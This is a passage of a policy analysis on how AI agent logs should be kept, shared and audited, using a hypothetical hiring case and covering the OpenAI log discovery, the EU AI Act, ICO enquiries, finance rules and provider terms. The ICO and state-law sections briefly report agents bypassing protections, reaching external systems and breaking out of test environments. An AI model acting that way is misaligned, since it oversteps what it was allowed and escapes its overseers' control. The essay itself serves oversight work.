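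Under zero retention, the AI provider keeps no logs, but its customer, such as a recruitment-software company, can still keep everything. The evidence disappears if the customer also deletes its copy, perhaps because it assumes the provider has one. A ban on zero retention would force the provider to hold thousands of CVs as well. Requiring the employer or the recruitment-software company to keep the record would preserve most of the evidence with less exposure, but the evidence would then come from a firm with an interest in the outcome.

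### The ChatGPT logs in court

A copyright case has tested how far a court will go in ordering a company to preserve and disclose such records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect those with zero-retention agreements, because it stored none of their content. The general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already set aside.

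OpenAI and the publishers next disputed how much the publishers could see. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations and first proposed a sample of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations in the sample that matched search terms related to the publishers' works. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

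OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the 20 million sampled conversations were unrelated to their claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their content, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were related. But Wang had found that the others could be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). She considered three privacy safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

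The argument about relevance also applies to hiring. The other 399 applications contain nothing about applicant 287, but an investigator needs them to find out whether the file tool failed once or repeatedly.

Removing names from logs only partly protects users, because what they write can still identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters traced one user from her searches. In the OpenAI case, the protective order matters more than removing names, because it limits who can read the logs and what they can do with them.

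In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Tests of the current product could not have replaced those logs, because the filter is now in place.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press). They accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are allegations, and OpenAI had not responded when the Associated Press published its story. On 2 November the parties were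 still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### The Information Commissioner's enquiries

On 8 October 2026 the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached external systems such as Hugging Face's. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's technology director, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

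The same day, the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The call creates no binding duties. The responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Several match the gaps in the recruitment case:

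- structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, in tamper-evident form
- summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used
- the information that deployers need from developers to settle who is legally responsible for the data
- how logging supports lawful decisions that have several stages

The ICO therefore seems to regard good logs as part of compliance, but it has not settled how much they should contain. *Innovation opportunities*, from its January report, identifies the amount and type of personal information needed to govern agents as a valuable research topic.

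The regulator's next publication on agents, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), came out on 13 November and covered online advertising. It finds that agents create no new set of data-protection requirements in this area, but that organisations may have to apply the existing ones differently. Organisations need evidence about their suppliers' data and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. If the ICO took the same view of hiring, an employer could not rely only on a recruitment company's promise that the platform provider deletes applicants' files. The findings will feed into the code of practice, which was still forthcoming at that date.

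### Ways to limit what an auditor sees

Several techniques let an auditor work with less personal data, and each hides something.

| Technique | In run 5521 | What it hides from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction when the harness writes an event | Software removes passwords, names and addresses before saving | The removed text, permanently, and any mistakes in the removal |
| Separate storage of content and metadata | The log keeps times, identifiers and file counts; another store keeps the CVs for a shorter time | After the content expires, whether the model misread a document |
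| Keys held by different parties | Opening the CVs takes two of three key-holders | Everything, if too few holders cooperate |
| On-site review | The auditor reads the log on the company's premises | Whatever the auditor has no time or tools to find |
| Queries that return only results | The auditor asks how many applications lost an attachment | Individual cases, and faults that nobody thought to ask about |

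Redaction is clearly right for passwords and access tokens, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the secret itself. File names are harder, because a name like "Novak_licence.pdf" identifies a person, but replacing it with "file" would hide which document arrived. Replacing it with "Licence, application 287" would protect the person's name and keep the evidence. The people writing redaction rules therefore need to know which questions an investigator will ask.

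If content is stored separately from the log, the choice of metadata in the log determines what an auditor can still check once the content is deleted. For example, if the log records that the file store held two attachments and the tool returned only one, an auditor can still find the fault after the employer has deleted every CV.

A key can be split among three holders using points on a line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The holders receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can reconstruct the line and trace it back to 7. A single holder can't narrow down the key, because one height is consistent with every possible starting point. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime.

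When the key to an encrypted log is split into shares, who holds the shares matters more than the mathematics. If the employer, the platform provider and a regulator each held one, the two firms could block the regulator by refusing together, and disclosing the log of run 5521 could harm them both. A legal duty to hand over a share on request would remove that veto. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the log if the provider keeps an unencrypted copy.

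On-site review keeps the files on the company's premises, but the auditor must be able to bring in the employer's database records for comparison.

Result-only queries can still reveal information about one person. An auditor could ask how many rejected applicants had a gap in their CV, then repeat the question without application 287, and the difference would reveal the answer for that person. One defence, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to each count. In its standard form, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5 that is about 2.8, so the auditor could tell 40 lost attachments from none but couldn't reliably detect a single lost attachment. The method therefore suits a regulator estimating the size of a fault, but it can't help an individual applicant who was affected.

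An auditor who relies on queries also has to trust whoever runs them. As a check, the auditor could first plant made-up applications with known faults and see whether the query finds them.

### Choosing a retention period

A fixed retention period is easy to automate and inspect, and applicants know how long they have to complain. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. But suppose the applicant receives an unexplained refusal in March and learns in October that the employer hired someone with the same licence. By then, the employer could have deleted the log under a six-month rule.

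If retention periods were tied to risk, companies would keep records for as long as the relevant kind of harm usually takes to come to light. This would fit the purpose of retention better, but companies have reason to rate their own products as low-risk, and nobody knows at the time of a rejection whether it will matter months later.

American hiring rules combine the two approaches. Federal regulations require private employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year after making the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. Since October 2025, California has required four years, and its rule covers data from automated decision systems.

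The cost of storage is a poor reason to prefer a short period. Assume the following:

- The agent makes 5 model calls for each of 400 applications, or 2,000 calls in a run.
- The log saves the full context of every call, averaging 100,000 tokens at 4 bytes each. That is 0.4 megabytes a call and 800 megabytes a run.
- Each application has 2 megabytes of attachments, which adds another 800 megabytes.
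- The employer does 50 such runs a year, and storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month.

One run takes up 1.6 gigabytes. With one-year retention, the store levels off at 80 gigabytes and costs $2 a month. With four-year retention, it reaches 320 gigabytes and costs $8 a month. Backups, searches and staff time would add to the cost, while compression would reduce it considerably because successive contexts repeat most of the same text.

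The privacy risk grows at the same rate and is harder to dismiss. One year of logs contains up to 20,000 applicants' files and four years up to 80,000, all of which a single breach could expose. Metadata could be kept longer at much less risk. At 4 events per call and 1 kilobyte per event, it would take up 8 megabytes per run, 0.5% of the full record.

For hiring, a reasonable rule would require keeping the full record for a year after the applicant learns the outcome, and the metadata for several years. A complaint would suspend deletion of records from the whole run, since the other applications in it may show the same fault. The suspension would have to bind all three firms. Otherwise the employer could keep its one-line database entry while the platform provider deleted its transcript on schedule.

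### Trade secrets and security

Companies can object that logs reveal how their products work. The objection has some merit for the recruitment company's instructions, the provider's compaction method and the employer's salary limits, which a competitor could use. But the facts that matter most to the applicant, the number of attachments the agent received and the absence of a human reviewer, reveal very little of value about a product's design.

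The EU's highest court dealt with a similar objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

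Confidential disclosure to an auditor largely resolves the concern about competitors, provided the auditor does not also work for one. It protects the public less, because an auditor bound to secrecy might not be able to warn other employers using the same faulty build. The confidentiality agreement should therefore let the auditor disclose such faults after giving the provider a short time to fix them.

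Secrecy agreements do not answer the security objection, because attackers can steal files from an honest auditor. An attacker who obtains a full log can also learn which tools an agent can use and which actions nobody checks. Providers can protect the logs better by giving the auditor fewer copies. The harness can redact credentials as it writes the log, and the auditor can read the log where it is stored, with each access recorded. Some risk remains, but the provider already accepts much of it by keeping detailed logs for its own engineers. Security is therefore a weak reason to stop an auditor from reading the existing logs, though it is a strong reason not to create a second store of applicants' files.

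## The legal routes for imposing these requirements

For a rule requiring companies to keep agent logs to help the applicant, the law has to name the company that must keep the log of run 5521, and a technical standard has to specify what the log contains. The company then has to produce the log as evidence, and an inspector has to be able to obtain and check it. The sanction for ignoring the duty also has to leave the company worse off than obeying it would.

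These measures do little if any one of them is missing. Sharif's log format has no legal duty behind it, so companies may ignore it. The EU's AI Act does impose logging duties on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing companies were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the duties for hiring systems by 16 months.

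Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although the postponed logging and documentation duties that could support an explanation do not start until December 2027. If asked about application 287, the employer could repeat the database entry, "no licence supplied", because the Act does not yet oblige it to keep anything more. The right may be weaker than Mahale suggests, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start in December 2027. Until then, the employer could argue that no hiring system is high-risk.

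The amendment added a sanction that the original Act lacked. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system comply with the Act, and breaching this duty can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Securing enough inspectors through legislation is harder. Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but only subject to the normal budget procedure.

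### When the AI Act's duties begin

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation and most enforcement powers |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts |
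| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If the agent rejected application 287 in December 2026, none of the three firms would owe anyone a log under the Act. They might not owe one in 2028 either, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date. The recruitment-software company could keep selling an old version to private employers and argue that its updates were minor. This argument should become harder to sustain because harnesses change so often, but the Act does not specify how many small changes add up to a significant one.

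Guidance on what counts as high-risk is also unfinished. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*. The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary".

### What the Act requires companies to record

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how the record-keeping duties fit together:

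- Under Article 11, the system provider must write technical documentation before selling the product and keep it up to date. It must hold this documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.
- Under Article 12, the product must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 13, the instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.
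- Under Article 19, the system provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Under Article 26(6), the deployer must do the same with the logs it controls.

The documentation could therefore remain available for more than nine years after the logs are deleted. A regulator who investigated the screening product in 2031 might learn how its designers meant the approval step to work, but find no record that manager H-2 had switched it off.

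The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the product after sale, and to let deployers monitor its operation. The Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring systems, so the company has to work out for itself that the number of attachments matters, perhaps with help from the European standard once it is finished.

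A company could therefore follow the wording of Article 12 and still keep poor records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this point about human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately. A log entry of "allow" for the rejection would record an event without showing whether a recruiter could have understood the decision and stopped it.

Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that no common agent framework produces an audit trail good enough for Article 12, because none records why an agent chose a particular tool or abandoned a plan. That is a high standard, since Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an investigator could trace the lost attachment from the tool result without knowing the agent's reasons.

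Finding the cause can be harder when several steps influence each other. Mahale gives a mathematical example with four steps, in which the second retrieves information, the fourth acts on it and the other two have no effect. An investigator might measure a step's influence by redrawing it at random, rerunning every later step, and averaging the change in the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, redrawing the useless first step lowers the result by 0.5, the same as redrawing the retrieval, because the retrieval runs again in both cases.

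If the investigator reuses the original random draws for the later steps, the useless steps correctly score zero. But with Mahale's values, the retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten, when its direct effect and its effect through the fourth step cancel out. To interpret a zero, the investigator would need a record of the random draws, which Article 12 does not mention. Mahale has not tried the method on a real system. For application 287, comparing the file store's record with event 5 would be simpler and probably sufficient.

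### Who owes which record for application 287

Suppose the Act's duties already applied to run 5521.

| Record | Who must create it | Who must keep it | Who must hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The recruitment-software company | The same company, for ten years | The same company, when an authority makes a reasoned request |
| Log of tool calls, results and permission checks | The recruitment-software company must build a product that can log; the platform provider's harness writes the entries | The recruitment-software company and the employer, each for the logs it controls | The recruitment-software company, for the logs it controls; the employer, under a general duty to cooperate |
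| Compaction summary or encrypted item | Nobody, unless it counts as a relevant event | Whoever controls it, if it counts as a log | The platform provider, if its contract requires this |
| Change history of the applicant database | Nobody under Article 12, if the database is separate from the AI system | The employer, where hiring or other law requires it | The employer |

The platform provider holds the best evidence, but Articles 19 and 26 give it no duty of its own to keep that evidence. Its separate duties as the model's supplier are to document the model, not a customer's run. An authority might reach the provider through general powers in product law, but the provider could have deleted the log by then.

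The Act does not define "control", and much depends on how the word is read. On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs on its own servers, while on a broader one it also controls any log it has a contractual right to retrieve. The narrow reading would give the recruitment-software company an incentive to choose a platform that provides no logs, since it would then have none to keep.

The written agreement under Article 25(4) best addresses that problem, because the duty to make one covers anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for the product. If the platform provider refused to export logs, the recruitment-software company might have no logs to keep under Article 19, but it would struggle to show that its product met Article 12 or that the agreement was adequate. A regulator could then act on those failures.

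Nobody has yet settled what such an agreement should look like. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reported in November that it had not. Suppliers of most tools under free and open-source licences are exempt, so a recruitment company that ran an open-source harness itself could not demand help from the harness's developers, though it would hold the logs.

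*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that contracts can divide tasks and liability between companies, but cannot change a role that the Act assigns based on the facts. The recruitment-software company could not stop being the system provider by adding a clause that named the employer as the provider.

The duties would be divided differently if the employer used a general-purpose agent to screen the applications instead of the recruitment company. Under Article 25(1), a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and share documentation, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer with all the duties and no right to the platform provider's help. Nannini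 and colleagues consider it an open question whether the hiring category covers general agent platforms that their providers never designed for screening.

Oversight would be much simpler if the platform provider instead sold the screening product itself, because the same company would supply both model and system and the AI Office would supervise it directly. The Office could order the company to retain all the data needed for an investigation, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if it resisted an inspection. National authorities would still supervise the employer. The Act thus gives regulators more control over one large company than over three companies that each hold part of the record.

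### Tools chosen during a run

Article 25(4) is written for companies that already know each other. Suppose the screening agent needs to check an applicant's licence. It searches a public directory of tools, finds a licence-checking service and sends it the applicant's name. The service returns "no record found", and the agent rejects the applicant. The recruitment-software company has no contract with the service and may never have heard of it.

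Nannini and colleagues identify this as a structural gap in the Act. The company running such a tool is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, and the Act merely encourages it to cooperate. The new fine for breaching Article 25(4) may not apply to it either, because the amendment limits the fine to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies a tool.

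Testing the product before sale cannot fill the gap, because an agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can take up to *kⁿ* paths. Ten tools and six steps allow a million paths, and none of them include tools that the agent discovers later.

Even without a contract, the harness can record the service's address, the description it supplied, the request and the full reply. That record would show the investigator that the rejection rested on "no record found", but not whether the service had searched the right register. For decisions about people, a sensible rule would let agents gather information with an unlisted tool only if the harness recorded the whole exchange, and would forbid them to reject anyone on that information alone. Tools that can change an applicant's status should come from a fixed list, each covered by a contract.

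### Record-keeping in American finance

American financial regulators already have most of what they need to impose these requirements, because brokerage firms had to keep records long before AI agents existed. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. According to Rhodes and Kang, it was the first to set out considerations on supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

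The report is guidance based on older, binding rules and creates no new duties. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their business, Rule 3120 requires them to test their supervisory procedures, and Rule 4511 requires them to keep books and records, for six years if no other period applies. The SEC's Rule 17a-4, which includes provisions on audit trails and undertakings from outside storage companies, governs how firms preserve many of those records.

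Rhodes and Kang match these rules to features of their own system, which records every step an agent takes and the permission for it. The rules do not clearly require such detailed records. If an agent sent a message to a customer or placed an order, the firm would normally have to keep the message or order, but it might not have to keep the search result that prompted the agent to act.

Financial supervision is strongest where the AI Act is weakest, because a brokerage firm is responsible for a missing record even if another company stored it. Sanctions are also credible. From 2021 onwards, the SEC fined dozens of firms a total of well over $1 billion for failing to preserve business messages that staff had exchanged on personal phones. JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $125 million. The SEC did not have to prove that the missing messages contained anything improper.

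That approach would suit the recruitment case, where the applicant cannot show what a deleted log contained. But FINRA's rules for brokers depend on a small, licensed industry that examiners visit regularly, and employers who hire electricians have no comparable supervisor.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have passed binding laws on the companies that train the most powerful AI models, but these laws address a different problem from oversight of the environments in which AI agents run.

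| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Main duties | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Not the law's distinctive feature |

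California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The platform provider in the recruitment case might be large enough to be covered, but the employer and the recruitment-software company would not be. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Wrongly rejecting an electrician is not a reportable incident, and none of the three laws gives the applicant or the employer a right to the log of run 5521.

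The laws could still improve the logs of agents that AI companies run internally. A developer cannot report within 72 hours that its agents broke out of a test environment unless its records show it. In Illinois, an auditor who checks a developer against a safety framework would have reason to ask for agent logs if the framework included a commitment to monitor agents. Ordinary customers would benefit only indirectly, for example if a platform provider built better logging for its own use and then sold it.

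California requires employers to keep hiring records for four years. This rule applies more directly to an agent that screens job applicants than SB 53 does, and it covers the employer regardless of which company made the model.

### Procurement

Public bodies can demand better logs without new legislation by refusing to buy products that lack them. For example, a city that uses software to screen applicants for electrician jobs could include logging requirements in its next contract for that software.

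Much of the content can come from Liu's criteria for the United Nations University, which include documentation of the harness, readable compaction summaries and the ability to replace the harness. These criteria are useful for showing how a product works in general. To investigate one rejection, the city would have to add a right to export the log of a particular run, a deadline for the export, and a sample file to test before signing.

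*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* recommends further terms, including audit rights, record retention, notice of material changes, control of subcontractors and help moving to another supplier. The subcontracting term matters most in the recruitment case because, without it, the city would have a contract with the recruitment-software company but no claim on the platform provider.

A network of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, drafted model contract clauses for AI in 2023 for European public buyers, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* notes. The clauses are voluntary, and each buyer has to adapt them.

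The US federal government has gone further on portability than on logs. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier with contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. Suppliers also need an agency's explicit consent before they use its non-public data to train commercial AI. In December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, OMB told agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's characteristics. Neither memorandum specifies which events an AI agent must log, so an agency could receive all of these documents and still be unable to find out why an agent had rejected someone.

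Purchasing conditions take effect quickly, but they bind only the companies that want the contract. A supplier may also offer good logs to the government and worse ones to everybody else. The government can discourage this by asking for the same logs in the standard product, which also spares small suppliers the cost of building a special version.

### Guidance in Singapore and China

Singapore issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the framework lists traceability and auditability as requirements, but criticises it and similar documents for assuming that one application carries out one transaction. In the recruitment case, each firm could follow such a framework without making its log match the other two firms' logs.

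*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies two Chinese documents that deal with logs. The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls on operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. China's computer emergency response centre has recommended a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The framework is compulsory only if a law or regulator requires companies to follow it, so the *Consensus* overstates its force by describing it as "mandating" logs.

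China's Cybersecurity Law is binding and requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the AI Act. The duty covers far more companies than the EU's list of high-risk uses, but it concerns network operation and security. A log could satisfy it by showing when the screening agent connected to the file store, even if it didn't show how many attachments the store returned.

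Guidance of this sort is still useful to a buyer or a court that needs to decide what a careful company would have done.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Binding? | Speed | Coverage | Enforceability | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Slow: hiring duties start in December 2027 | High-risk uses across the economy | Large fines, but untested for these duties | High, with simplified documents and lower maximum fines |
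| Financial record rules | Yes | Already in force | Regulated financial firms | Strong | High, though firms already keep records |
| State frontier laws | Yes | In force or starting in 2027 | The largest model developers | Fines; outside audits in Illinois | Very low |
| Hiring-record and data-protection law | Yes | Already in force | Most employers | Depends on complaints and on regulators' resources | Moderate |
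| Procurement | Through the contract | As fast as the next purchase | Suppliers to that buyer | The buyer can withhold payment or leave | Can exclude small suppliers if each buyer's terms differ |
| National guidance | No | Months | Anyone who chooses to follow it | None directly | Low |

No single route is both quick and broad enough. For hiring, existing employment and data-protection law looks like the best place to start, because it already applies to the employer and gives applicants someone to complain to. But it covers the platform provider poorly. Article 25(4) of the AI Act can eventually cover the suppliers, and public buyers can test the contract terms before 2027 so that regulators have working examples to copy.

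The burden on small firms depends heavily on who has to build the logging. The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for technical documentation, and caps their fines at the lower of the two limits. Neither measure helps a recruitment start-up obtain a log from a much larger platform provider. If the provider had to offer a complete log export as a standard feature, it would build the feature once and thousands of small customers could use it.

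### A minimum requirement

A rule for agents that make or prepare decisions about job applicants could have seven elements:

1. **Responsibility.** The system provider and the employer must make sure that a log exists and remains available, even if another company stores it. A company controls a log if it has a right to obtain it or could reasonably have negotiated one.
2. **Events.** The log covers the start of each run, changes to settings, compaction, tool calls with their results, permission checks and every change to an applicant's status. It identifies the versions of the model, harness and product.
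3. **Context.** For each decision, someone keeps a copy of what the model received, in any documented format.
4. **Outside check.** Each status change carries an identifier that also appears in the employer's own database.
5. **Retention.** Companies keep the full record for a year after the applicant learns the outcome. A complaint suspends deletion at every company in the chain.
6. **Handover.** An authorised investigator receives a readable export within 15 working days.
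7. **Suppliers.** Every supply contract passes these duties on. Where an agent uses a tool without a contract, the harness records the whole exchange.

The period in the sixth element is a judgement, and regulators should adjust it once they see how long exports take. The broad definition of control is the most contestable part, since companies would have to argue about contracts they never signed. Without it, though, a company with a weaker contract would have a lighter duty.

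European authorities could introduce much of this under powers they already have, with varying force:

| Element | Existing power | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the harness and its settings | The Commission can amend the required contents of technical documentation under Article 11(3) | Covers the product's documentation, not individual runs |
| Events, context and outside check | The European logging standard, or common specifications from the Commission if standards fail to appear | Companies may comply by other means if they can justify them |
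| Meaning of "control" | Commission guidelines, which since the amendment must also cover deployers' duties in Article 26 | Not binding on courts |
| Retention | National law, since the Act's six months gives way to other rules | Could differ between countries |
| Handover | Authorities' right to request logs under Article 21 | Reaches only logs under the system provider's control |
| Suppliers | The AI Office's model terms under Article 25(4) | Voluntary |

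Adding hiring to the Act's own list of compulsory log fields would be cleaner, but the Commission cannot do it alone. Its delegated powers cover the contents of technical documentation but not Article 12, which contains the list, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act again.

In the UK, the ICO could include the elements in its forthcoming statutory code on automated decisions. American regulators could state that an agent's tool results are among the hiring records employers must already keep. If employers challenged that statement in court, regulators might need to change the rules formally.

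A sanction for missing logs would have to be heavy enough that firms don't benefit from deleting them. EU product-liability law offers a model. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. That law covers injury and damage rather than the loss of a job, but hiring law could adopt the same presumption. If no firm could produce the log for application 287, the employer would have to reconsider the application and show that the original rejection was sound.

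## How providers' terms become fixed before rules are written

Until the AI Act's hiring duties begin in December 2027, platform providers will largely decide what an employer can learn about a run like 5521. Software companies are already building products around those decisions. The more they build, the harder the terms will be to change later, and a regulator may end up accepting terms that are poorly suited to oversight.

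Five kinds of term matter here:

- **Contract clauses** cover who may end or change the service and how much notice they must give.
- **Default retention** is how long a provider keeps files and records if the customer changes nothing.
- **Export limits** determine which parts of an agent's state the customer can take away.
- **Data formats** determine whether other software can read what the customer takes.
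- **Audit conditions** cover who may inspect the service, what they may see and who pays.

### From a default to a rule

Suppose a provider deletes idle workspaces after two weeks to save on storage costs. The recruitment-software company designs its complaints process around that limit. Makers of monitoring tools assume the same two weeks, so moving to a provider with a longer period would mean replacing those tools as well as the agent. When a regulator later asks the industry how long workspaces should last, most companies answer "two weeks", and the regulator adopts that figure.

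Only the early part of this sequence is well documented for agents.

| Step | Evidence for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A provider sets an early default | Providers publish deletion times, storage limits and export options | Documented |
| Customers invest | Companies are building on hosted services, but figures on how much state they have stored are scarce | Partly documented |
| Other firms build tools around the default | Developers download MCP's libraries more than 400 million times a month; there is less evidence about any one provider's terms | Documented for shared protocols, inferred for providers' terms |
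| Switching costs rise | Some state works only with its original provider, but good figures for the cost of a move are lacking | Mostly inferred |
| Regulators adopt existing practice | The ICO has asked developers about their logs and will use the answers in its code | Inferred |

The evidence conflicts on how hard it is to switch providers. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* argues that providers train models for their own harnesses, so a model may do worse in another harness. It adds that a customer who switches models and gives the new one plain text can pass on the old model's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. Liu and Han's experiments weaken the first point, because changing the harness usually made little difference to success on coding tasks. The second point is more convincing, because one provider's encrypted reasoning does not work with another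 provider's model.

Switching providers should also get harder as agents run for longer, since an agent with three years of memories would clearly be harder to move than one that started this morning. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'*, quotes Matt Wood, who leads AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), as expecting agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years", though this is a seller's forecast.

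### OpenAI and Amazon's hosted service

In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a hosted service for agents on Bedrock, the part of AWS that offers AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains that the service carries forward an agent's memory and history, the state of its tools and workflows, its use of the environment, and its permissions, so developers don't have to build this themselves. This information is also most of what an investigator would want to examine and what a departing customer would want to take with them.

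The emphasis on stored state also had a legal use. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's Azure was then the only outside cloud that could offer OpenAI's stateless interface, which treats each request separately. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out that a runtime that keeps state fell outside Microsoft's right. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity, and AWS introduced OpenAI's models a day later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. The arrangement had seemed likely to divide the market, but it lasted only two more months. However, some of the world's largest companies negotiated that change, and a recruitment-software company on a standard contract has far less bargaining power.

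The service is now called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview on 28 April, and the service was in public preview by 1 December, according to a later OpenAI announcement (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes the service as combining OpenAI's models and Codex harness with AgentCore, Amazon's infrastructure for running agents. If the recruitment company used it, the case would involve a fourth firm, because AWS would run the service while OpenAI supplied the model and the harness.

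Amazon (2026) promises that each agent has its own identity, "logs every action for auditability" and runs inside the customer's environment. A separate identity would help an investigator distinguish the agent from recruiter R-14. The promise about logs is too vague to test, because an "action" might include the request for attachments but not the reply that contained only one. AWS does not state on its product page which fields it logs, how long it keeps them, how a customer exports an agent's state, or how an auditor gets access.

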